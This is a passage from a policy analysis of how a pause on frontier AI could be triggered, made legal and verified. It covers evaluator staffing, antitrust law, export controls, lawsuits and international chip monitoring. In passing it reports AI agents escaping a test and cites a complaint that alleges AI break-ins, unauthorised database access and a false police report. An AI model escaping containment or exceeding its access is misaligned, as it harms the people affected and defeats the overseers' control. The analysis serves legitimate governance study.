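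Pay is a harder problem. The US civil service caps most salaries at just under $200,000, and AISI advertised research jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000. Both are around half of what Karpf says Anthropic offers for entry-level work. Some people with government experience also move to the companies. The science committee's chair complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, including AI research.

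Even so, outsiders may need fewer people than these comparisons suggest. METR's November assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 × 11). Repeating it every quarter at six developers would take 660 person-weeks a year, or about 14 full-time staff, and AISI had seven times as many. Those 14 people would assess only the speed of research, and others would have to cover biological weapons, hacking and misalignment. A government could still afford that many people, but it would have more trouble getting METR's level of access at all six companies.

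### How fast outsiders can act

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, Google would release about 45 more models in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a government has to set up a regulator only once, and the bill's emergency powers would start almost immediately. Each review brings a new delay. METR's published reviews of the August report came out 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models they covered, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Asking reviewers to write faster would help less than having evaluators already working inside the company, who can start before a model is finished, or licensing, which makes the developer wait for the review.

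A slower authority also has to set a lower trigger for a pause. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 on some capability score, and the score doubles every six months. An authority that needs six months to get from the trigger to a halt has to set the trigger at 50, because the score will double before the halt takes effect. In general, if the authority needs *L* months and the score doubles every *d* months, the trigger has to be at 100/2^(*L*/*d*). The score is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any measure that grows exponentially.

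| Time from trigger to halt | Trigger if the score doubles every 6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 months | 71 | 50 |
| 6 months | 50 | 25 |
| 18 months | 12.5 | 1.6 |

A developer that can halt a training run the same day can let its models get very close to a dangerous level of capability. A slow authority has to stop models far short of that level, or it will act too late. This problem gets much worse if progress speeds up, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic. That is a good argument for letting a party that can act quickly order the halt, but the same party doesn't have to choose the threshold for halting, since a legislature can set it in advance.

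### The forecasting record

Whoever chooses the number needs some idea of how quickly models will reach it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders came closest, though they expected slightly too much.

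Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most but also guessed too low, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, when they had already reached 94% by September.

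In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a similar experience. On 14 January, Cotra guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By early March, the estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra felt the forecast was much too conservative.

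This record favours the developers to some extent. Their leaders know what they are about to build and how much they will spend on it, so some of their forecasts are plans. They also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and over these 18 months that bias happened to make their forecasts more accurate. Being right about revenue and benchmark scores also doesn't mean they are right about whether the resulting models are dangerous.

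Part of the outsiders' error probably came from missing data. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project and others revised their forecasts after METR published its November findings. Their earlier mistakes are a reason to give them more data, and perhaps to set the trigger for a pause lower than their forecasts alone would suggest. The mistakes are a weaker reason to exclude outsiders from setting the trigger, because it can be a test result, which works whether a model reaches it next spring or in 2030.

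### Closing the gap by law

If outsiders lack data more than understanding, a law could require companies to share the data. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes outside knowledge of automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Some governments have begun to require disclosures from frontier developers, but those rules don't focus on automated AI research. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI published a detailed account of the break-in and let outside researchers see more, but that no rule required it to publish that much.

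A law could require developers to show inspectors their progress measurements and the scores of unreleased models, and penalize anyone who leaks them. Congress could also just demand the METR report. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. METR's progress between July and November suggests that such access would close much of the gap.

A legal right to see every score wouldn't close the whole gap, because a developer can hand over only the measurements it has, and those are getting worse. Cotra's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly everything in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers have this problem too, so it isn't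 a reason to leave the decision with them.

Inspectors also need to know what to ask for. METR learned this partly from interviews with people who were willing to talk, but staff may say less to a government inspector when a lawyer is in the room. A law protecting employees who volunteer information would help. Letting the same inspectors visit several developers would also help, because they would notice when one company lacked data that all the others kept.

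### Disagreement that access cannot settle

Even if a law gave everyone concerned the full METR report, they would still disagree about a pause, because many who accept the same findings already disagree about how to respond. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR that its own progress has about doubled in speed, but opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz also accepts the finding, and thinks continuing will probably kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

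Part of this dispute is still about facts. Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree sharply about how likely catastrophe is, and better evidence could in principle bring their views closer. But people who agreed on the odds could still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk, and more data wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

People could read METR's October review correctly and still disagree about whether to pause. Those who believe critics should have to prove that a model is dangerous can cite the reviewers' low estimate of the risk and let training continue, while those who believe developers should have to prove that it is safe can cite the reviewers' criticism of the evidence and order a halt. More access might change what METR finds next time, but it wouldn't settle which side should bear the burden of proof.

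## What the law allows companies and governments to do

A halt also has to be legal, whichever side bears the burden of proof. In the earlier example of a six-month halt on any training run above 10²⁷ operations, each developer could decide to stop by itself, the chief executives could agree to stop together, or a regulator could order them to stop. US law treats these three cases very differently, even though the halt would be the same.

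### Each developer decides alone

No US law requires a company to train a bigger model, so Anthropic or Google could stop at any time without permission, though it would still have to pay for the chips it had ordered. Shareholders might complain that the board was giving up profits, but American judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make carefully and in good faith. Anthropic and OpenAI have extra protection because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects.

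A company that promises to pause and then doesn't could face a penalty in California. Under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore legally drop a promise to pause, as long as it revises the framework before breaking the promise.

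Competition law is no great obstacle either. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the main US law against collusion applies only where there is an agreement, and a company acting alone hasn't made one. If Anthropic announced a halt, and OpenAI read the news and then announced its own, that would normally be legal too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough for a lawsuit without facts suggesting that they agreed on it.

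An offer to stop if others do is legally riskier than a decision to stop alone. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to tell a rival how they could end a price war. The FTC treated the invitation itself as unfair competition, whether or not the rival accepted. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if other developers verifiably did so is similar. It is easier to defend, because Anthropic was mostly asking for a public system of verification, and the First Amendment gives companies wide protection when they ask government to act. But a cautious lawyer would still prefer that the company simply announce its own pause.

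### The chief executives agree

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks that a halt by one developer would achieve little, but that a joint halt might be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take. A joint halt is also the kind of cooperation most likely to be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, so courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Price-fixing is the best known, but agreements between competitors to limit output usually get the same treatment because, in the Supreme Court's words, "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

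Companies can raise profits by limiting output, even if they never discuss prices. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $5 billion on their next model, mainly to take customers from one another. If all four go ahead, they spend $20 billion in total, customers get better models, and market shares barely change. If they agree to skip a generation, they save the $20 billion, but customers don't get the better models. The companies save the same amount whether they stopped out of fear of a catastrophe or to save money, so a judge can't determine their motive from the agreement alone.

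Competition law is meant to keep companies in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, because customers usually benefit when rivals can't trust each other to stop competing. The case for a joint pause is that competition in this industry endangers everyone else, but a court enforcing the Sherman Act isn't supposed to assume that.

Governments have also taken legal action against companies for slowing down technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. European law is more explicit, since Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The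 EU can excuse an agreement that promotes technical progress and shares the benefits with consumers, but a pause does not easily fit that description.

Developers would reply that their reason is safety. Engineers made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Their association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers couldn't challenge that decision in court. So even under the rule of reason, a judge might refuse to consider the danger.

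Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a developer. But a badly built bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the difference is one of scale. No developer can know in advance whether a judge would think that difference large enough to justify a different result.

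The risk also depends on the design of the pause. Felstead examined the versions of Alaga and Schuett's Coordinated Pausing scheme and added a halt required by statute.

| How the developers stop | What connects them | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each stops voluntarily | Public pressure | Little |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor | One company's failed test stops the others | Real, but easier to defend |
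| All sign one agreement | Promises to each other to stop | High, and possibly illegal automatically |
| A statute requires it | The same legal duty | Almost none |

A developer needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating before it can trust its rivals. Felstead points out that these would also prove to a court that the companies had made an agreement. A vague understanding would be legally safer, but it would probably collapse within weeks.

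### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives endorsed pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in federal court in northern California. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs use AI products in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent other customers too. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that a slowdown would harm them by making paid AI subscriptions worth less.

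According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, all the facts in the consumers' case come from executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The consumers call the deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In this account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance.

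The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew the risk, because they asked for an antitrust waiver, and that they acted with intent, because they went ahead without one. Amodei had written that developers would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or for legislation, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

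They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. After *Professional Engineers*, they may not need to.

The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether the companies agreed to do anything in particular. When Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, neither named a limit, a date or a model his company would hold back. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that anything slowed down, since Google and OpenAI were both releasing new flagship models in November. Lehane's remark helps them most, because it points to weeks of private talks. If the companies fail to get the case dismissed early, the plaintiffs could demand records of what the three developers discussed.

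The plaintiffs want treble damages, meaning three times the customers' loss. For example, if 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a six-month halt makes their subscriptions worth 10% less, the loss is $360 million and the damages are $1.08 billion. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount. A company with OpenAI's revenue could afford that, though business customers might add much larger claims. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which might matter more because it could stop the companies from coordinating at all. There is no reported ruling yet.

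The suit probably had an effect as soon as it was filed. Felstead says a developer's chief lawyer must decide whether to spend years in court against private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Even a lawyer who expects to win might advise against the pause.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Congress could remove the problem by giving developers an antitrust exemption, but the proposals vary widely in what they would allow. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Under such an exemption, OpenAI could tell Google how its agents had escaped from a test, but the two companies still couldn't agree to stop training. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust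 exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

By October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By calling the bid "moat-digging," the administration accused the companies of using safety to keep competitors from catching up. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

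The two requests can be consistent. A company could want a law and, in the meantime, permission to act without one. But Ferguson has reason to be suspicious, because companies that can agree to limit competition have less need for a regulator who might limit them more.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They would rather give safety talks a formal structure until Washington has better leadership. The law already allows much of this. Developers can describe a dangerous flaw to each other or publish their test methods, because neither limits what anyone sells. Competitors who meet for such purposes commonly follow a written agenda with a lawyer present, and give sensitive data to an outsider who passes on only what everyone needs. On this view, an exemption would add little except permission to restrict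 output, which competition authorities are least willing to allow.

The objection to this view is that companies may avoid even lawful talks. Felstead argued in an earlier piece for Lawfare that the mere possibility of an investigation can deter companies from cooperating, and suggested that Congress copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), applies the same concern to joint safety testing and pooled resources. He still opposes a general exemption for AI developers. He therefore disagrees with Hanley and Rao mostly about how nervous the companies' lawyers are, and the weeks of talks Lehane described suggest that some of them aren't very nervous.

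For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, surveyed a politically mixed group of antitrust experts. Almost none want Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, but most would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. One expects a standard-setting body to work well enough under present law, and another would skip the issue and regulate the developers directly. A third fears that if officials may weigh safety against competition, companies will soon ask them to weigh every other social goal too. One respondent did want an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

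Another opposed a general exemption because industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A safety standard written by the leading AI developers could likewise exclude open-weight models.

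The Chamber's experts mention two existing ways to get guidance. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Developers could ask about a plan as specific as the six-month halt. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop consumers like the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, or bind a state attorney general. The officials who would write it also work for an administration that has just accused the companies of trying to shield themselves from competition.

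Congress has also passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from being treated as automatically illegal under antitrust law and from triple damages. Developers could probably use it for shared work on alignment, but it doesn't cover a pause because it excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research.

President Trump's signature also wouldn't protect the companies that signed the White House accord if they used their regular meetings to agree on a halt. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that such approval gives no immunity unless Congress has provided for it.

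### A regulator orders it

A company that obeys a binding law isn't conspiring with anyone, so a halt ordered under a statute avoids nearly all of the antitrust risk. Felstead considers that the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The bills before Congress would create some version of the power to order a halt. Until one of them passes, an official would have to find that power in a law written for another purpose. The president can't create it alone. In 1952, the Supreme Court made Harry Truman return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

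The nearest thing to a precedent is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China, but had never sent one covering every foreign national.

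Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second ground justifies keeping a model from a Canadian office worker.

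Both grounds also require an export. Someone abroad who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on servers Anthropic controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that this kind of remote use is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests many members think the department doesn't have that power yet.

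The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that giving foreign rivals access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. The rivals can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train their own on the answers. But export rules let companies share a finished program with foreigners inside the United States even though a patient engineer can work out parts of the original code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing the program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make access to the model one.

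Even if the June order was lawful, the government couldn't use the same power to halt training for six months. A training run in Tennessee on American chips with American staff involves no export. The department could require licences for foreign employees who work directly with a model's parameters, since such work probably counts as a release, according to the Harvard essay. That would hurt every developer that employs many foreign researchers, but the remaining staff could keep training the model.

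Other statutes are even less suited to imposing a pause. The president's emergency powers over foreign transactions extend to some cloud services, but they too require a foreign connection, and Congress has excluded "informational materials" from them. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but this did not give officials the power to stop a run.

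### Challenges to an order

A developer challenging a training halt based on these laws would probably first argue that the agency lacked the power to order it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance. An order stopping the whole AI industry under an export law would be easy to challenge on both grounds.

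Getting a judge to hear these arguments in time is harder. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to show that officials acted entirely outside their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order on June 23. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order a week later. By then the order, whose legality was doubtful, had been in force for 18 days, longer than OpenAI's own training halt in the autumn.

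A clear statute would end the argument about agency power but not the constitutional arguments, the first of which concerns free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Legion LegalTech has made a related argument that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which the Harvard essay calls plausible.

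A free-speech challenge works better against limits on release than against a halt to training. A training limit of 10²⁷ operations applies regardless of the model's output, and courts usually accept a rule like that if it serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on models that can explain how to culture a virus depends on the content of their output, so the government would have to meet a stricter standard to justify it. An order against publishing an open-weight model would also be vulnerable, because publishing is closer to speech than training is. Computing power is a crude trigger for a pause, but it may be the easiest one to defend in court.

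Developers could also demand compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and a regulation that goes too far can count as taking it. The best guide is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Landowners near Lake Tahoe couldn't build for 32 months while planners studied how to protect the water, and they argued that this alone entitled them to payment. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that judges have to weigh the length of a temporary ban together with the owner's losses and reasonable expectations.

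A developer facing a six-month halt would have a weaker claim than those landowners, because it could use the same chips to serve customers with its existing models. The claim would be stronger if the halt lasted years. Even then, courts usually award money, so the government could keep the halt in place if it paid.

### A judge orders it

Groups can ask a court for a pause without an agreement or a regulator. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to freeze the development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their request goes well beyond a six-month halt. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting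 or directing research into such systems on its own.

Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the five practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, then describes other alleged incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after the complaint, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

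The nonprofits also rely on executives' own warnings that these systems could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company are defending suits in California from one group of plaintiffs who say they illegally agreed to slow down and another who say they are illegally failing to stop. Both groups cite as evidence what the companies' leaders said in public about the danger. If either suit succeeds, executives may say less, and the public would lose one of its few sources of early warning.

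No statute expressly forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to show that it breaks a broader law or persuade the court that it is unfair. They must also show that they lost money or property themselves, although in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can do this by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission. California judges can also decline a case under this law if it would require them to settle complicated economic policy that belongs with the legislature, and whether the world should build superintelligence looks like such a question.

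If the court went ahead anyway, one judge would make most of the five decisions. The judge would decide whether the evidence of danger was sufficient, order the halt, punish breaches as contempt of court, and lift the order when circumstances changed. Checking compliance would probably require an outside expert. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a "more capable" system, which the 2023 open letter left undefined.

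A court has some advantages over the other candidates. Witnesses testify under oath, both sides question each other's experts, and the judge gives reasons that a higher court can review. A judge could also make Anthropic produce the unredacted METR report, which a committee of the British Parliament has so far failed to do, and could keep the report confidential. But judges see only the evidence that the parties bring them, and few of them could tell a good safety test from a bad one. The legitimacy argument also applies to judges, because Californians elect their trial judges but don't choose them for their views on how much risk the world should take.

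An injunction would bind only the companies in the case and those working with them. Amazon, which also trains frontier models, isn't a defendant, and neither is any Chinese developer.

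## Whether a pause can be checked and enforced across borders

Like that injunction, an order from a national government can't reach a developer in another country. Critics of a national pause argue that it would only give the lead to another country, most likely China. Whether they are right depends on how big the American lead is and how fast Chinese developers could advance without a more advanced American model to follow.

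### How long one country could pause alone

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed models, which only their developers can run, are American. The gap between them is therefore a rough measure of the American lead. The research group Epoch AI finds that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Suppose the United States halts training for six months and Chinese developers continue at their present speed. If the Chinese developers start four months behind, they catch up after four months and end up two months ahead. If they start nine months behind, American developers are still three months ahead when they resume training.

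The four-month figure may understate the lead. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. American developers also delay the release of some of their best models. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models about four months before it released one generally.

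Chinese developers have also relied on American technology to stay this close. Parekh lists three sources of help: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and answers from American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. In November Washington and the American developers moved to block all three, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six. An American halt would cut off part of this help, since there would be no new American models to copy. If Chinese developers could work only half as fast without them, a four-month gap would take eight months to close.

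Getting ahead would take a lot of computing power, where the American lead is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

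Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s can do 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, Horinger would need nearly five months for the 10²⁷-operation run in the earlier example, and Colossus 2 about ten days. A run ten times larger would take Horinger almost four years and Colossus 2 three and a half months. The real times would be longer, since both sites also run other work. During a six-month American halt, Chinese developers might well catch up with today's best models, but they would struggle to get far beyond them on Chinese chips.

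This gap won't close soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

But Chinese companies also train models abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that they have remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to about one million H100s this year, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, and may have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Washington can't cut off that access, comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 makes a long American pause look safer than it is.

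Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, another country would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The benchmarks are consistent with the first estimate, and both figures suggest that one country could pause briefly without losing its lead, but not for long. For a longer pause, each government would need to know that the other had really stopped.

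### How to check that a country has stopped

A government can't see a training run from outside, but it can look for the chips used in one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate memory production. Inspectors at these factories could record each new chip and trace it to its buyer. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and police and intelligence agencies would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, compulsory reporting and tips from insiders.

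Next, each country would declare where its data centres are and the number and type of chips in each, with serial numbers where possible. Other governments would compare this list with what they knew from the factories. If TSMC's records showed 500,000 chips going to a country that declared 430,000, somebody would have to explain the other 70,000.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for undeclared ones. Cottier and Bye studied Horinger without a visit, using satellite pictures they bought to count the cooling units on the roofs and work out how much electricity the computers inside could use. What looked like steam above one tower and blurred fan blades on others indicated that the buildings were running. Their 90% range for the site's computing power was still wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. A government could find a large data centre this way, but it would need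 people inside to count the chips.

The last step is to find out what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Training a model requires the chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so inspectors could monitor the cables or require slow ones. They could also measure power and heat and install tamper-proof cameras. They could ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample to see whether the results match. If none of this gave a clear answer, the chips would have to be switched off. Chips might eventually have built-in mechanisms that report how they are being used, but Scher and colleagues think these would take another two to five years to develop, and that an owner could probably get around today's versions.

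How well this works depends heavily on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The table applies these estimates to a country that wants to break a limit secretly within six months, assuming that 16 chips perform 10²² operations a week.

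| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in six months | Finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 64,000 | Probably easy |
| 10²⁶ operations | 6,400 | Probably possible |
| 10²⁵ operations | 640 | Uncertain |
| 10²⁴ operations | 64 | Difficult |

A six-month halt at 10²⁷ operations would therefore be fairly easy to check, even between governments that distrust each other. A limit of 10²⁴ would require inspectors to account for almost every small cluster in the country. In the earlier payoff example, the chance of detection would be high under the first limit and low under the second.

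### What the inspectors would miss

Counting chips does not stop developers from improving their training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 5.8 × 10²⁶ in six months. A developer could spend the halt improving its methods and then train that model within the legal limit on computing. Progress can also be sudden, as when the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

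A secret project could also divide its work among many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together do 10²⁴ operations in about a week if they coordinated perfectly. The connections between distant buildings are currently too slow for that, but researchers are looking for ways to train models with less communication.

Research that uses existing models is probably the largest gap. A data centre running an old model might be serving customers, or it might be using the model to write code and plan experiments for its successor. Scher and colleagues admit that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking that an old one is doing nothing dangerous. They weren't very worried about this, because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That has changed. METR's November assessment attributed most of the speed-up at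 Anthropic to AI, so a halt that covered only training would let much of the research continue.

To close these gaps, governments would have to restrict the research itself and monitor people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, including about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. They propose that American and Chinese officials interview these researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations, much as Anthropic now hosts evaluators from METR. A few researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

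Even checks on computing power would require companies to disclose much more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China is using its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

### An international authority

If no government can see or stop AI development in other countries, perhaps no single government should be in charge of a pause. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty, with 15 articles, that would put an international coalition in charge. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

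The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the proposed maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what the best models of the time had used because nobody knows where the danger begins and because methods will keep improving to some extent despite a ban on research. Exceptions would be possible for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

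Countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would update the list every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips but might have to move smaller clusters into larger, monitored buildings.

Two bodies would run the coalition. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and choose the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body would employ the specialists who track chips, review training plans and adjust the limits. It could also order a halt to a training run that showed worrying capabilities. Either government could veto any of its decisions.

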